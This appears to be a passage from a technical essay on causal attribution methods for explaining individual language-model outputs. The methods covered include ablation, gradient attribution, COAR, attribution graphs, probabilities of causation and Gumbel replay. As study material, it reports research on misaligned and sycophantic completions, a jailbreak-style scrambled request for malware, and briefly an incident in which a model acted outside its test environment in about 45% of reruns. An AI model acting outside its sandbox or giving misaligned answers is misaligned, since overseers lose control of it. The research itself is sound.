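Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, by ablating components that are active and injecting high activations into components that are not. A component then counts if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting it produces the behaviour. This test would catch A and D, because either can produce "Mary" when the other heads are silent, and it would also catch B. That makes it better for listing every component that can produce the name, but worse for explaining this particular "Mary", since B wrote nothing.

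The other problem Mueller raises is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducked. The boulder did not cause his survival, because he would have survived without it.

The same thing can happen with heads A and B. Suppose that on one prompt A writes 0. B writes 2 because A wrote 0, and the network answers "Mary" because B wrote 2. But A writing 0 didn't cause the answer, since the network would have given the same answer even if A had been active.

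If A causes B and B causes C, A sometimes causes C too. Mueller quotes a result of Halpern's that guarantees this when every route from A to C passes through B and A can bring about every value that B can take. He expects these conditions to be rare for single neurons or heads, because a network has so many parallel routes. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck of the required kind, but it is too large to interpret. Evidence for each link in a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the earliest component caused the output, and the end-to-end effect must be tested separately.

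Requiring an end-to-end effect can also leave out relevant components. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Their circuit contained a layer 3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing led into it because they had traced only effects on the final prediction. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. These earlier features help explain how the layer 3 feature became active, even if each has little effect on the prediction by itself.

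### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to interpretability, with refusal as their example:

- Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
- Intervention: if we change those activations, does the rate of refusal change?
- Counterfactual: on this one prompt, where a user tricked the model into complying, would a certain change have made it refuse?

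Most evidence that a component can produce certain outputs comes from interventions, but the claim that it caused a particular output is counterfactual. Counterfactuals are a rung above interventions in Pearl's causal hierarchy, and evidence from one rung doesn't settle questions on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers make claims that are stronger than their evidence in this way. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and rated each claim's method and wording separately. In 53.5% of the 185 suitable claims, the wording was higher than the method, usually by one rung.

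I wouldn't put much weight on that percentage. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings under human supervision. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the exercise from a fixed prompt, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and agreement about the wording fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The percentage depends heavily on how raters read a few common words. The instructions to the raters treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist at the end of the paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Hedged claims got the same rating as unhedged ones. Under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases, the figure drops to 47%. Joshi and colleagues present the work as a pilot study of how readers might take the wording, and say it doesn't show the findings themselves to be unreliable.

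Joshi and colleagues' more important argument is that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the unobserved background factors behind the actual run, action makes the change, and prediction works out the result with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching carries out only the action. The other steps need a structural model that patching doesn't provide.

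This would be a serious obstacle in medicine. If a patient took a drug and recovered, whether she would have recovered without it depends on facts about her body that nobody recorded, and nobody can run her illness again. But a network's forward pass, its computation from prompt to logits, is deterministic. Urbaniak and colleagues note that in any deterministic model, fixing the background fixes every value inside the model. Given the weights and the prompt, nothing is left to infer, and the prediction step is a second run with one activation changed. (Picking a token at random from the resulting probabilities is a separate matter.) Mueller, who co-wrote both papers, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks for roughly this reason. Even the rater instructions in the 2026 study list patching on a given prompt as counterfactual evidence.

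I think the reply succeeds for claims about heads, neurons and layers as such. We can find out what the model would have computed if a head had output 0 on this prompt by rerunning the model with that change, and no hidden fact could make the rerun wrong.

Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the claim is about a concept. A rerun alone cannot establish that the model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful. The rerun replaces one vector with another, and it takes a further assumption to say that the first vector amounted to recognising harm.

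A counterfactual test on a single prompt doesn't handle preemption either. To show that a component was necessary, Joshi and colleagues propose setting it to zero on that prompt and checking whether the output changes. Head A fails this test because zeroing it leaves the output unchanged. They add that one has to specify what stays fixed, which determinism doesn't settle.

### What the investigator has to choose

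Whether a head counts as a cause can depend on the choice of ablation baseline. Suppose A writes 2 on three-quarters of similar prompts and 0 on the rest, averaging 1.5. With B held at 0, replacing A's output with 0 changes the answer, but replacing it with 1.5 doesn't. Both experiments are valid. The first compares this run with one in which A contributed nothing, and the second with one in which A contributed its average amount.

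Each baseline has drawbacks. Mueller considers zero unprincipled unless the component is normally at zero, as the latents of a sparse autoencoder are. An average may be a value that never occurs, such as the centre of a circle on which the activations of two neurons always lie. A value from another prompt does occur naturally, but the result is then relative to that prompt and explains only why the model answered "Mary" rather than, say, "Susan".

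Halpern's definition lets x′ be any value that the model allows, so what counts as a cause depends on which values are allowed. The toy heads could write only 0 or 2. If B could also write −2, changing its output from 0 to −2 would bring the sum to 0, and B's output of 0 would become a but-for cause of "Mary". Researchers can scale up the vectors that real heads write, and a sufficiently extreme output from almost any head could change almost any answer. Unless we restrict x′ to values that the head takes on comparable prompts, nearly everything in the model will qualify as a cause.

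What to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the question. An engineer who plans to delete A wants to know what the model will do afterwards, so B should be free to respond, and the correct answer is that the deletion won't help. An investigator who wants to know where the score came from in this run should hold B at 0. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* shows how much the surroundings matter in a toy network, where it tests candidate circuits by swapping activations between two runs. Several candidates tied with perfect scores when the circuit's own activations were swapped, and only swapping everything outside the circuit singled one out.

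The investigator also chooses the components. If A and D are in the same layer and we treat the layer as one component, that component is a cause by itself (with B still held at 0), and the overdetermination disappears. Adding detail can have a similar effect. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning and a dropped match would each be enough to burn down a forest, so each is only part of the cause. When he adds variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become a full cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it serves their purpose.

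Attribution still isn't arbitrary, because once someone has made these choices, a rerun can prove the claim wrong. But "A caused this output" leaves the choices out. The toy network supports the more specific claim that, on this prompt, the answer would not have been "Mary" if A had written 0 instead of 2 and B had written nothing.

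## Measuring a component's part in one output

Halpern's definition sorts components into causes and non-causes. Researchers who study real models usually want a score for each component, so that they can rank thousands or millions of them. Several methods score components on a single prompt, but they measure different things, so they can give conflicting results for the same head on the same prompt.

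### Direct logit attribution

The simplest method splits up the final residual stream, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write as x = Σ o_c, where o_c is the vector that component c wrote. If σ is the scale factor by which the model divides the stream, and w is the vector that converts the result into a particular token's logit, the gap between two logits has one term per component:

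$$\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} = \sum_c \frac{o_c \cdot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

Each term is one component's direct share of the logit gap. Splitting this gap is better than splitting the logit of "Mary" alone, because a head that adds 2 to every logit would get a high score for "Mary" without changing any probabilities.

This method handles preemption well. In the toy network, head A's share is 2 and that of its silent backup B is 0.

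This measure fails when a component works through other components. In the Mary circuit, a head that detects the repeated "John" may write almost nothing that directly favours "Mary", so its share can be close to zero even if the answer depends on it. The measure overstates head E's part, because it counts the full 2 that head E wrote but assigns the penalty that head E triggered only to head F.

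The scale factor causes a smaller error. Suppose the gap before scaling is 30, of which one head contributed 20, and σ is 10. After scaling, the gap is 3 and the head's share is 2. But σ depends on the size of the whole stream, and without the head it might fall to 6. The scaled gap would then be 10/6, or about 1.7, so removing the head would reduce the gap by about 1.3 instead of 2.

### Ablation on one prompt

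Ablation on a single prompt picks up the indirect effects. With component c set to a baseline value b, its effect is

$$\text{effect}_c(b) = m(\text{ordinary run}) - m(c \leftarrow b)$$

Here m is some measure of the output, such as the logit gap. When the head that detects the repeated "John" is removed, the name movers may attend to "John" again, which shrinks the gap. Removing E also removes the penalty, so E's effect is correctly 0. However, A's effect is also 0, because B takes over.

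The result also depends on the baseline b. Suppose a head adds 5.0 to the logit of "the" on an average prompt, 5.2 on this prompt and 4.2 on a similar prompt that the model continues differently. If later layers pass the contribution on unchanged, the head's effect is 5.2 with a zero baseline, 0.2 with an average baseline and 1.0 with a baseline from the other prompt. With an average baseline, a head that makes the same essential contribution on every prompt has a measured effect of zero. As before, the right number depends on what the investigator wants to compare this run with.

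This method requires a separate run for every component, which is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small but not for an autoencoder with two million latents.

### Gradient times activation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI avoids this computation. They take a completion the model produced and measure its log-loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text. They then ask how much L would rise if one latent went back to its average value. If L would rise, the latent made the completion more likely.

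Let a be the activation vector at one token, ā its average over many prompts, and d the latent's direction, with length 1. The ablation changes the projection a·d to ā·d, and the rise in loss is

$$\Delta L = L(\bar a \cdot d) - L(a \cdot d)$$

For a small change, the rise is approximately the slope of the loss multiplied by the change in the projection. The slope along d is g·d, where g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation, and the change is (ā − a)·d. This gives

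$$\Delta L \approx (g \cdot d)\,\big((\bar a - a) \cdot d\big) = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give a and g at every token. Computing each latent's score then takes only two dot products.

Consider two latents at the same token:

| | Slope g·d | Distance above average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent P | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent Q | −0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

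The loss is four times as sensitive to P as to Q, so P is the better choice for steering the model toward this completion. But P was at its average, so although it could cause this completion, it didn't do so here. Q was well above its average, and returning it to the average would raise the loss by roughly 1.5, making the completion about 4.5 times less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise note that a method using only the gradient finds latents that could cause a completion, whereas their method looks for latents that did. They therefore recommend using text that the model sampled itself rather than text that somebody else wrote.

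A score of 0 means only that P contributed no more than usual. If P's average is far from zero, it may still have made its usual contribution. The formula also uses the projection of the whole activation onto d, whether or not the latent is active in the autoencoder, so other latents that point partly in the same direction can raise this latent's score.

The approximation is poor when the slope changes between a and ā. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and prefers the one it gives by a logit gap of 5, and that one latent contributes 6 to that gap. The answer has a probability of 99.3%. Without the latent, the gap would be −1 and the probability 27%, so the true rise in loss is 1.31. But the model is already so confident that small changes in the gap barely affect the loss. The slope is only −0.0067, which gives a score of 0.04, about thirty times too small. Dupre la Tour and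 Mossing used this approximation but acknowledge the problem. They mention a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the slope over the whole path from baseline to actual value and would recover the 1.31 in this example.

### What OpenAI's two case studies tested

In the first case study, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. The researchers sampled it repeatedly to collect 35 pairs of completions. Each pair contained one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they subtracted the aligned completion's score from the misaligned one's and averaged the differences over the pairs, then kept the top 100 latents. The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

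For comparison, the researchers also ranked latents by how much their activity differed between the misaligned model and an aligned one, as the earlier persona-latent study did. In both cases, the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by this difference, and more of them could steer models toward or away from the behaviour.

The same latent ranked first in both case studies. It is most active on heated political writing, and the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it also had the strongest effect of any latent in both studies, raising misalignment by 53% (presumably percentage points, since the model had shown none before steering) and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

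These results don't attribute any particular completion to the provocative latent. Averaging over 35 pairs shows which latents tend to favour misaligned answers, but this one could rank first while contributing nothing to some of the 35 misaligned answers. Steering again tests whether the latent can produce misalignment, and the tests that steered toward misalignment used a different model from the one that wrote the completions. Steering also mainly checks only one of the two factors in the score, the slope, which latent P also has. To check the product of the two factors, one could set the latent to its average on each of the 35 prompts and measure how much less likely the misaligned completion became. This would take only a few dozen extra runs per latent.

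Subtracting the scores has another consequence. The researchers score the tokens of the prompt, and both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so a is identical for the two. Only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{\text{bad}} - \delta_{\text{good}} = -\big((g_{\text{bad}} - g_{\text{good}}) \cdot d\big)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big)$$

The provocative latent was exactly as active on those tokens when the model went on to answer well. A high score means its activity made the bad answer more likely, but the activity didn't determine which answer the model would give.

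### Learning the effects from many random ablations

Gradients describe small changes around the ordinary run. COAR, short for component attribution via regression, uses large ones. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), who introduced it in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate random subsets of components many times on the same input and record the output each time. They then fit a linear model:

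$$f(S) \approx \beta + \sum_{c \in S} \theta_c$$

S is the set of components left intact. The score of component c, θ_c, estimates how much the output usually changes when c is removed along with a random selection of other components.

These methods can give very different scores in the toy networks. The table gives each head's score for the total written in favour of "Mary", with zero as the baseline. For COAR, each ablation removes half the heads at random.

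| Head | What it did | Direct share | Ablated alone | Gradient × activation | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | Nothing, but would have replaced A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Wrote 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | Wrote 2 and triggered F's penalty | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| F | Wrote −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

(A and B belong to one network, and D, E and F to another.)

COAR finds the redundancy that single ablations miss, but it gives A and B equal credit. Changing the fraction of heads removed would not change this, because B produces the score whenever A is removed and B is kept. A head can therefore have a high COAR score even if it did nothing on the prompt.

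The gradient method gets A right by accident. It is supposed to approximate ablation, which gives 0 for A, but it misses the effect of B because B switches on only when A falls all the way to 0 and doesn't respond to a small change in A. The gradient method is wrong about E for the same reason. No column is right about both A and E, so it is worth computing at least the direct share and the ablation effect and investigating any head for which they differ.

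### Tracing why each head attended where it did

A score for a name mover doesn't explain why the head attended to "Mary". Franco and colleagues developed ACC++ to trace this on a single prompt, using one forward pass of the original model. Before it turns them into weights, a head's attention score for a pair of tokens is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

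where x_d is the stream at the token the head writes to, x_s is the stream at the token it attends to, and Ω is a fixed matrix for the head. The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition of Ω, which splits the matrix into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. Other components can influence the head's attention by writing along these directions. ACC++ works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens.
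2. Write x_d as the sum of the vectors that earlier components wrote there.
3. Split each of those vectors along the directions u_k, so that every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by integrated gradients and remove them from the top until the head's attention weight on the pair falls below a threshold. The signals removed are the ones that ACC++ keeps as causes.

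The procedure for x_s is similar. To build a circuit, the researchers start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then repeat the steps for the heads that sent each signal until none are left to trace.

On the Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 under the researchers' previous method. The reduction is larger in Gemma-2 2B, from 688 nodes and 7,086 connections to 87 and 215.

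Franco and colleagues then compared the circuits for different prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits form two clear clusters, depending on whether the correct answer is the first or second name in the sentence. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, appears in both clusters but receives very different signals. In a sentence that begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, this signal isn't available, and the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depend on the prompt's wording instead.

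So "the name mover produced this answer" may be true of two prompts for different reasons. An engineer who traced an error to that head would still need to know which signals it had received on that prompt, and a circuit averaged over both sentence types would mix them together. (Whether two such circuits count as different mechanisms is a separate question.)

The counterfactual in step 4 shows that the head would have attended less to "Mary" without certain signals, but not that the model would have given another answer. When Franco and colleagues removed subsets of the signals, performance on the task often changed measurably, which is some evidence that the answer also depends on them. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the trace stops at MLPs, so it doesn't identify what caused an MLP to send its signal. The labels are also tentative. In a test of whether a label fits the signal better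 than chance, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the most ambitious method, which builds a graph of the steps from the prompt to one output token, with interpretable features as the nodes. MLPs are the main obstacle, because their nonlinear functions make it hard to say how much one feature contributed to another. The researchers therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the MLPs compute. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

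Substituting the transcoder for every MLP produces a replacement model that roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model with the best transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original's confidence was at least 80%.

To explain a particular output, researchers build a local version of the replacement model for that prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns and scale factors fixed. At every token and layer, it adds an error node, which is the vector difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. The local version matches the original model exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses. The exact match is therefore not evidence that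 the features explain the output.

With attention and scale fixed, the input to each feature t is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes s:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activity of node s and w is the strength of its connection to t. Each term is an edge in the graph. This method applies direct logit attribution to every intermediate feature as well as to the logits, so it can count features that act through other features. To measure a node's total influence, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and then add up the node's paths to the output, counting each path as the product of its edges. This influence score was a significantly better predictor than the direct edges of how ablating a feature affected the output.

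When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=", the graph contains three main paths. One works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the other two estimate the size of the sum, one more precisely than the other. The answer 95 needs both kinds of information, so it would be wrong to credit it to the last-digit path alone, which doesn't favour 95 over 85. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, so the last digit changed but the estimate of the size didn't. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that a mechanism may be worth identifying even if it isn't strictly necessary for the output.

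Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture when Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut goes directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step can determine the answer, but it doesn't establish how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer.

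### Where the graphs run out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. An incident investigator can't choose the prompt, so will probably fail more often than not, at least with the 2025 version of the method.

The method sometimes fails because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "(B) 1945". According to the graph, it wrote "B" because a feature for the letter B was active on the correct option. The graph doesn't explain how Haiku identified that option, because this happened in the attention patterns.

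In other cases the error nodes are too large. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, writing the request in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. These have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

The graphs also show only active features, but an output may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. If it wrongly treats a name as familiar and makes something up, that is partly because the "can't answer" features stayed off. A researcher has to suspect this and add those features to the graph by hand.

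### Whether the replacement works the same way

Even a graph without error nodes might describe a computation that the original model never performs, because training rewards a transcoder for matching outputs, whether or not it computes them the same way. Ameisen and colleagues want the transcoder to compute outputs as the model does, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. Their transcoder must match the output of every MLP layer and not just the final answer, which limits how much its computation can differ from the model's but doesn't rule out a difference.

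*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a small model that takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. When one particular list made up 5% of the training data, a transcoder trained to imitate the model learned a feature that recognised that list and produced its answer. The transcoder's output for the list looks right, but its explanation is wrong, because the original model has memorised nothing. The feature disappeared when the transcoder was trained to respond to small changes in the input in the same way as the model. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

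*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the cross-layer design makes such errors more likely. The paper is the write-up of a one-week research sprint and also appears in the listings of the 2026 ICML conference. The researchers built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer and wrote the final answer from there. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps.

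Training favours explanations that skip intermediate steps because of the penalty that keeps features sparse. Once a feature is active in an early layer, letting it write to later layers too adds little to the penalty, and much less than activating new features there.

Establishing that this happens in real models is harder. The researchers studied how Gemma-2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, they found general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features specific to the licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Steering against the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had much the same effect in a made-up licence, so those features are probably real. But the researchers concede that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the cross-layer account could be right. They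 suggest penalising each layer's output separately. A commenter who tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

To test a graph, researchers intervene in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original and local replacement models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The tests in the case studies could be stricter. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a group of features to the negative of their actual values, keep attention fixed and report the layer where the effect is largest. If later layers respond linearly, flipping a feature's sign has twice the effect of setting it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues add that their way of intervening guarantees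 some agreement between features, and they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Attribution graphs now take much less computation to make. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing one took between a few seconds and a minute or two for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library and uses it to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. It reports a completeness score of about 0.95, which means error nodes supply only a small part of the input to the important nodes. However, a high score doesn't rule out a skipped step. The transcoder that skipped one in the XOR network made no errors, so its completeness would have been perfect.

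The same objection applies to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). Its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the model 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why a circuit was missing from that model. Close agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a replacement can match the output and still leave out an intermediate step.

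Researchers can avoid the problem by tracing the original model. ACC++ does this for attention, and Franco and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues (2026) that traces circuits through a model's own MLP neurons. This removes the risk that a replacement model computed the output differently, but researchers again have to explain the output in terms of neurons, which are hard to interpret.

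## From average rates to one sampled answer

Many of the outputs people want explained are whole answers rather than single tokens. Researchers usually study these by sampling a model many times with a component intact and many times with it ablated, then comparing how often a behaviour appears. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 20% of its answers with the component intact and 16% with it ablated. (Measuring a gap this small reliably would take a thousand or more answers per condition.) On average, the component makes dangerous advice more common. But if a patient who received one of the dangerous answers asks whether that answer depended on the component, the two rates barely narrow down the possibilities.

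### What 20% and 16% allow

It is tempting to reason that ablation removes a fifth of the dangerous answers, so each one has a one-in-five chance of having depended on the component. In fact that is the lowest possible figure. Imagine 1,000 runs of the intact model, each with its own random draws, and imagine repeating every run with the same draws and the component ablated. The results could turn out in any of these ways, among others:

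| Effect of ablation | Dangerous both times | Only with component | Only without it | Neither time | Share of dangerous answers that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never creates a dangerous answer | 160 | 40 | 0 | 800 | 20% |
| Makes the second outcome unrelated to the first | 32 | 168 | 128 | 672 | 84% |
| Prevents every original case and creates others | 0 | 200 | 160 | 640 | 100% |

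Every row has 200 dangerous answers with the component and 160 without it, so further sampling cannot reveal which row is true.

The quantity in the last column is Pearl's probability of necessity. Write x for "the component was intact", y for "the behaviour appeared", and x′ and y′ for their opposites. Then

$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

This is the probability that the behaviour would have been absent if the component had been ablated, given that the component was in fact intact and the behaviour did appear. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far two rates can narrow it down:

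$$\frac{\max[0,\;P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\;P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here the lower bound is 0.04/0.20, or 20%, and the upper bound is 0.20/0.20, or 100%. The formula requires that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups of runs, which holds when researchers decide which runs to ablate. Tian and Pearl prove that no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

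One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that ablation never creates the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it. Under this assumption, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. Monotonicity is often reasonable in medicine, where a toxin may harm some people and protect nobody. It is less safe in a neural network, because a component can promote a behaviour on some runs and suppress it on others.

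The lower bound can still be useful. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. In that case the lower bound is above 50%, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. In the medical-advice example, the risk ratio is only 1.25, well short of doubling.

When the two rates are equal, the lower bound is zero, but the upper bound may still be 100%. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, clearer signs of a real network left the rate of acting outside the test environment at about 45%. The signs may have made no difference, but the same rates would appear if they had prevented this behavior in some runs and caused it in just as many others. That seems unlikely, but the rates alone do not exclude it.

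### What steering measures instead

Steering provides evidence about a different quantity, the probability of sufficiency:

$$\text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

The probability of sufficiency is the fraction of runs with the component off and the behaviour absent in which switching the component on would have produced the behaviour. In the medical-advice example, it lies between 4.8% and 23.8%.

The toxic persona latent is a cleaner case because the original GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0% without steering. Its 57% rate with steering is therefore the probability of sufficiency for that kind of steering, apart from sampling error. It also follows that every misaligned answer from the steered model depended on the steering. The fine-tuned models gave malicious answers without steering. To estimate how often the latent was necessary for those answers, researchers would have to remove its contribution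 from those models and compare the rates with and without it.

Tian and Pearl describe necessity as applying to specific events and sufficiency to general tendencies. An attribution claim concerns a specific event, so a high probability of sufficiency cannot replace evidence of necessity.

Necessity also differs from causation. It is the but-for test expressed as a probability, so head A in the earlier toy network scores 0 because it had a backup. Urbaniak and colleagues object that both probabilities ignore which causal path was active in the case at hand. Tian and Pearl themselves cite Pearl's demonstration that these probabilities are too crude for causes that act through several stages.

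### Narrowing the range

More information about the individual case can tighten the bounds. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, narrows them using measured characteristics of the people in a study, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

For a language model, the obvious characteristic to use is the prompt. Suppose the rates of 20% and 16% are averages over two equally common kinds of prompt:

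| | Component intact | Component ablated | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about symptoms | 30% | 32% | 0% to 100% |
| All questions | 20% | 16% | 25% to 100% |

Any dangerous answer about a dose certainly depended on the component, but the rates give no information about whether a dangerous answer about symptoms did. Anyone who applied the overall range to a particular answer would have missed both facts, so it makes sense to measure the rates on the exact prompt that produced the answer.

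Records of ordinary runs can help too, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who don't. Based on the trial alone, the chance that the drug was necessary for a particular user's death could be as low as 12.5%. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug, and 2 in every 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who refuse it.

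Combining the two sets of figures shows that every user who died would have lived without the drug. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Patients who refuse the drug are half the population and die at a rate of 28 in 1,000, so they account for all 14 of those deaths, and none would occur among the patients who chose the drug.

Researchers could do something similar with a latent that is active in some ordinary runs and inactive in others. They would record whether it was active in each run, then ablate it in a fresh sample. If the rate of dangerous answers under ablation were no higher than the fraction of all ordinary runs in which the latent was inactive and the answer was dangerous, every dangerous answer given while the latent was active must have depended on it. Tian and Pearl chose their numbers to produce such a clear result. Real data would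 usually give only a range for the share of those answers that depended on the latent.

### Replaying the same random draw

Much of this uncertainty disappears for a single token. The forward pass is deterministic, so one rerun with the component ablated gives the token's exact new probability. An investigator can say without further assumptions that ablation lowers this token's probability from 20% to 16%.

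It is harder to tell whether the model would still have produced the token if the component were changed, because a random draw chose the token. The test has to change the component and keep the draw the same. A second run with a new draw doesn't show what would have happened in the first, just as treating a second patient doesn't show what would have happened to the first patient.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed a way to do this for medical treatment policies, so that doctors could review individual patients whom a different policy might have saved. Applied to a language model, their method works as follows:

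1. For each token i in the vocabulary, draw a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and convert it into noise, gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). Numbers produced this way follow a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add each token's noise to its logit and choose the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly.
3. To find the counterfactual token, ablate the component, compute the new logits, add the same noise as before and choose the highest total again.

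If nobody saved the noise, one can draw many sets of noise and keep those that would have produced the observed token. A faster method samples suitable noise directly. Each remaining set yields a counterfactual token, and together they give a probability for each possible replacement. Inferring the noise from the observed token is the abduction step. The network's own computation doesn't need this step, but it is needed here because the random draw happens outside the network.

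### Why the sampler matters

The result of the replay depends on how one models the randomness. Suppose the intact model sampled token 2 from the following distribution, and ablation changes the probabilities as shown. The numbers come from an example in Oberst and Sontag.

| Token | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Another standard way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw one random number, and choose the token whose stretch contains it. With the tokens in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the draw must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.5. After ablation, token 3 occupies that stretch, so the model would have produced it. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the model would have produced token 4 instead. Under Gumbel replay, the model would have produced token 2 again with about 77% probability, and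 otherwise token 4.

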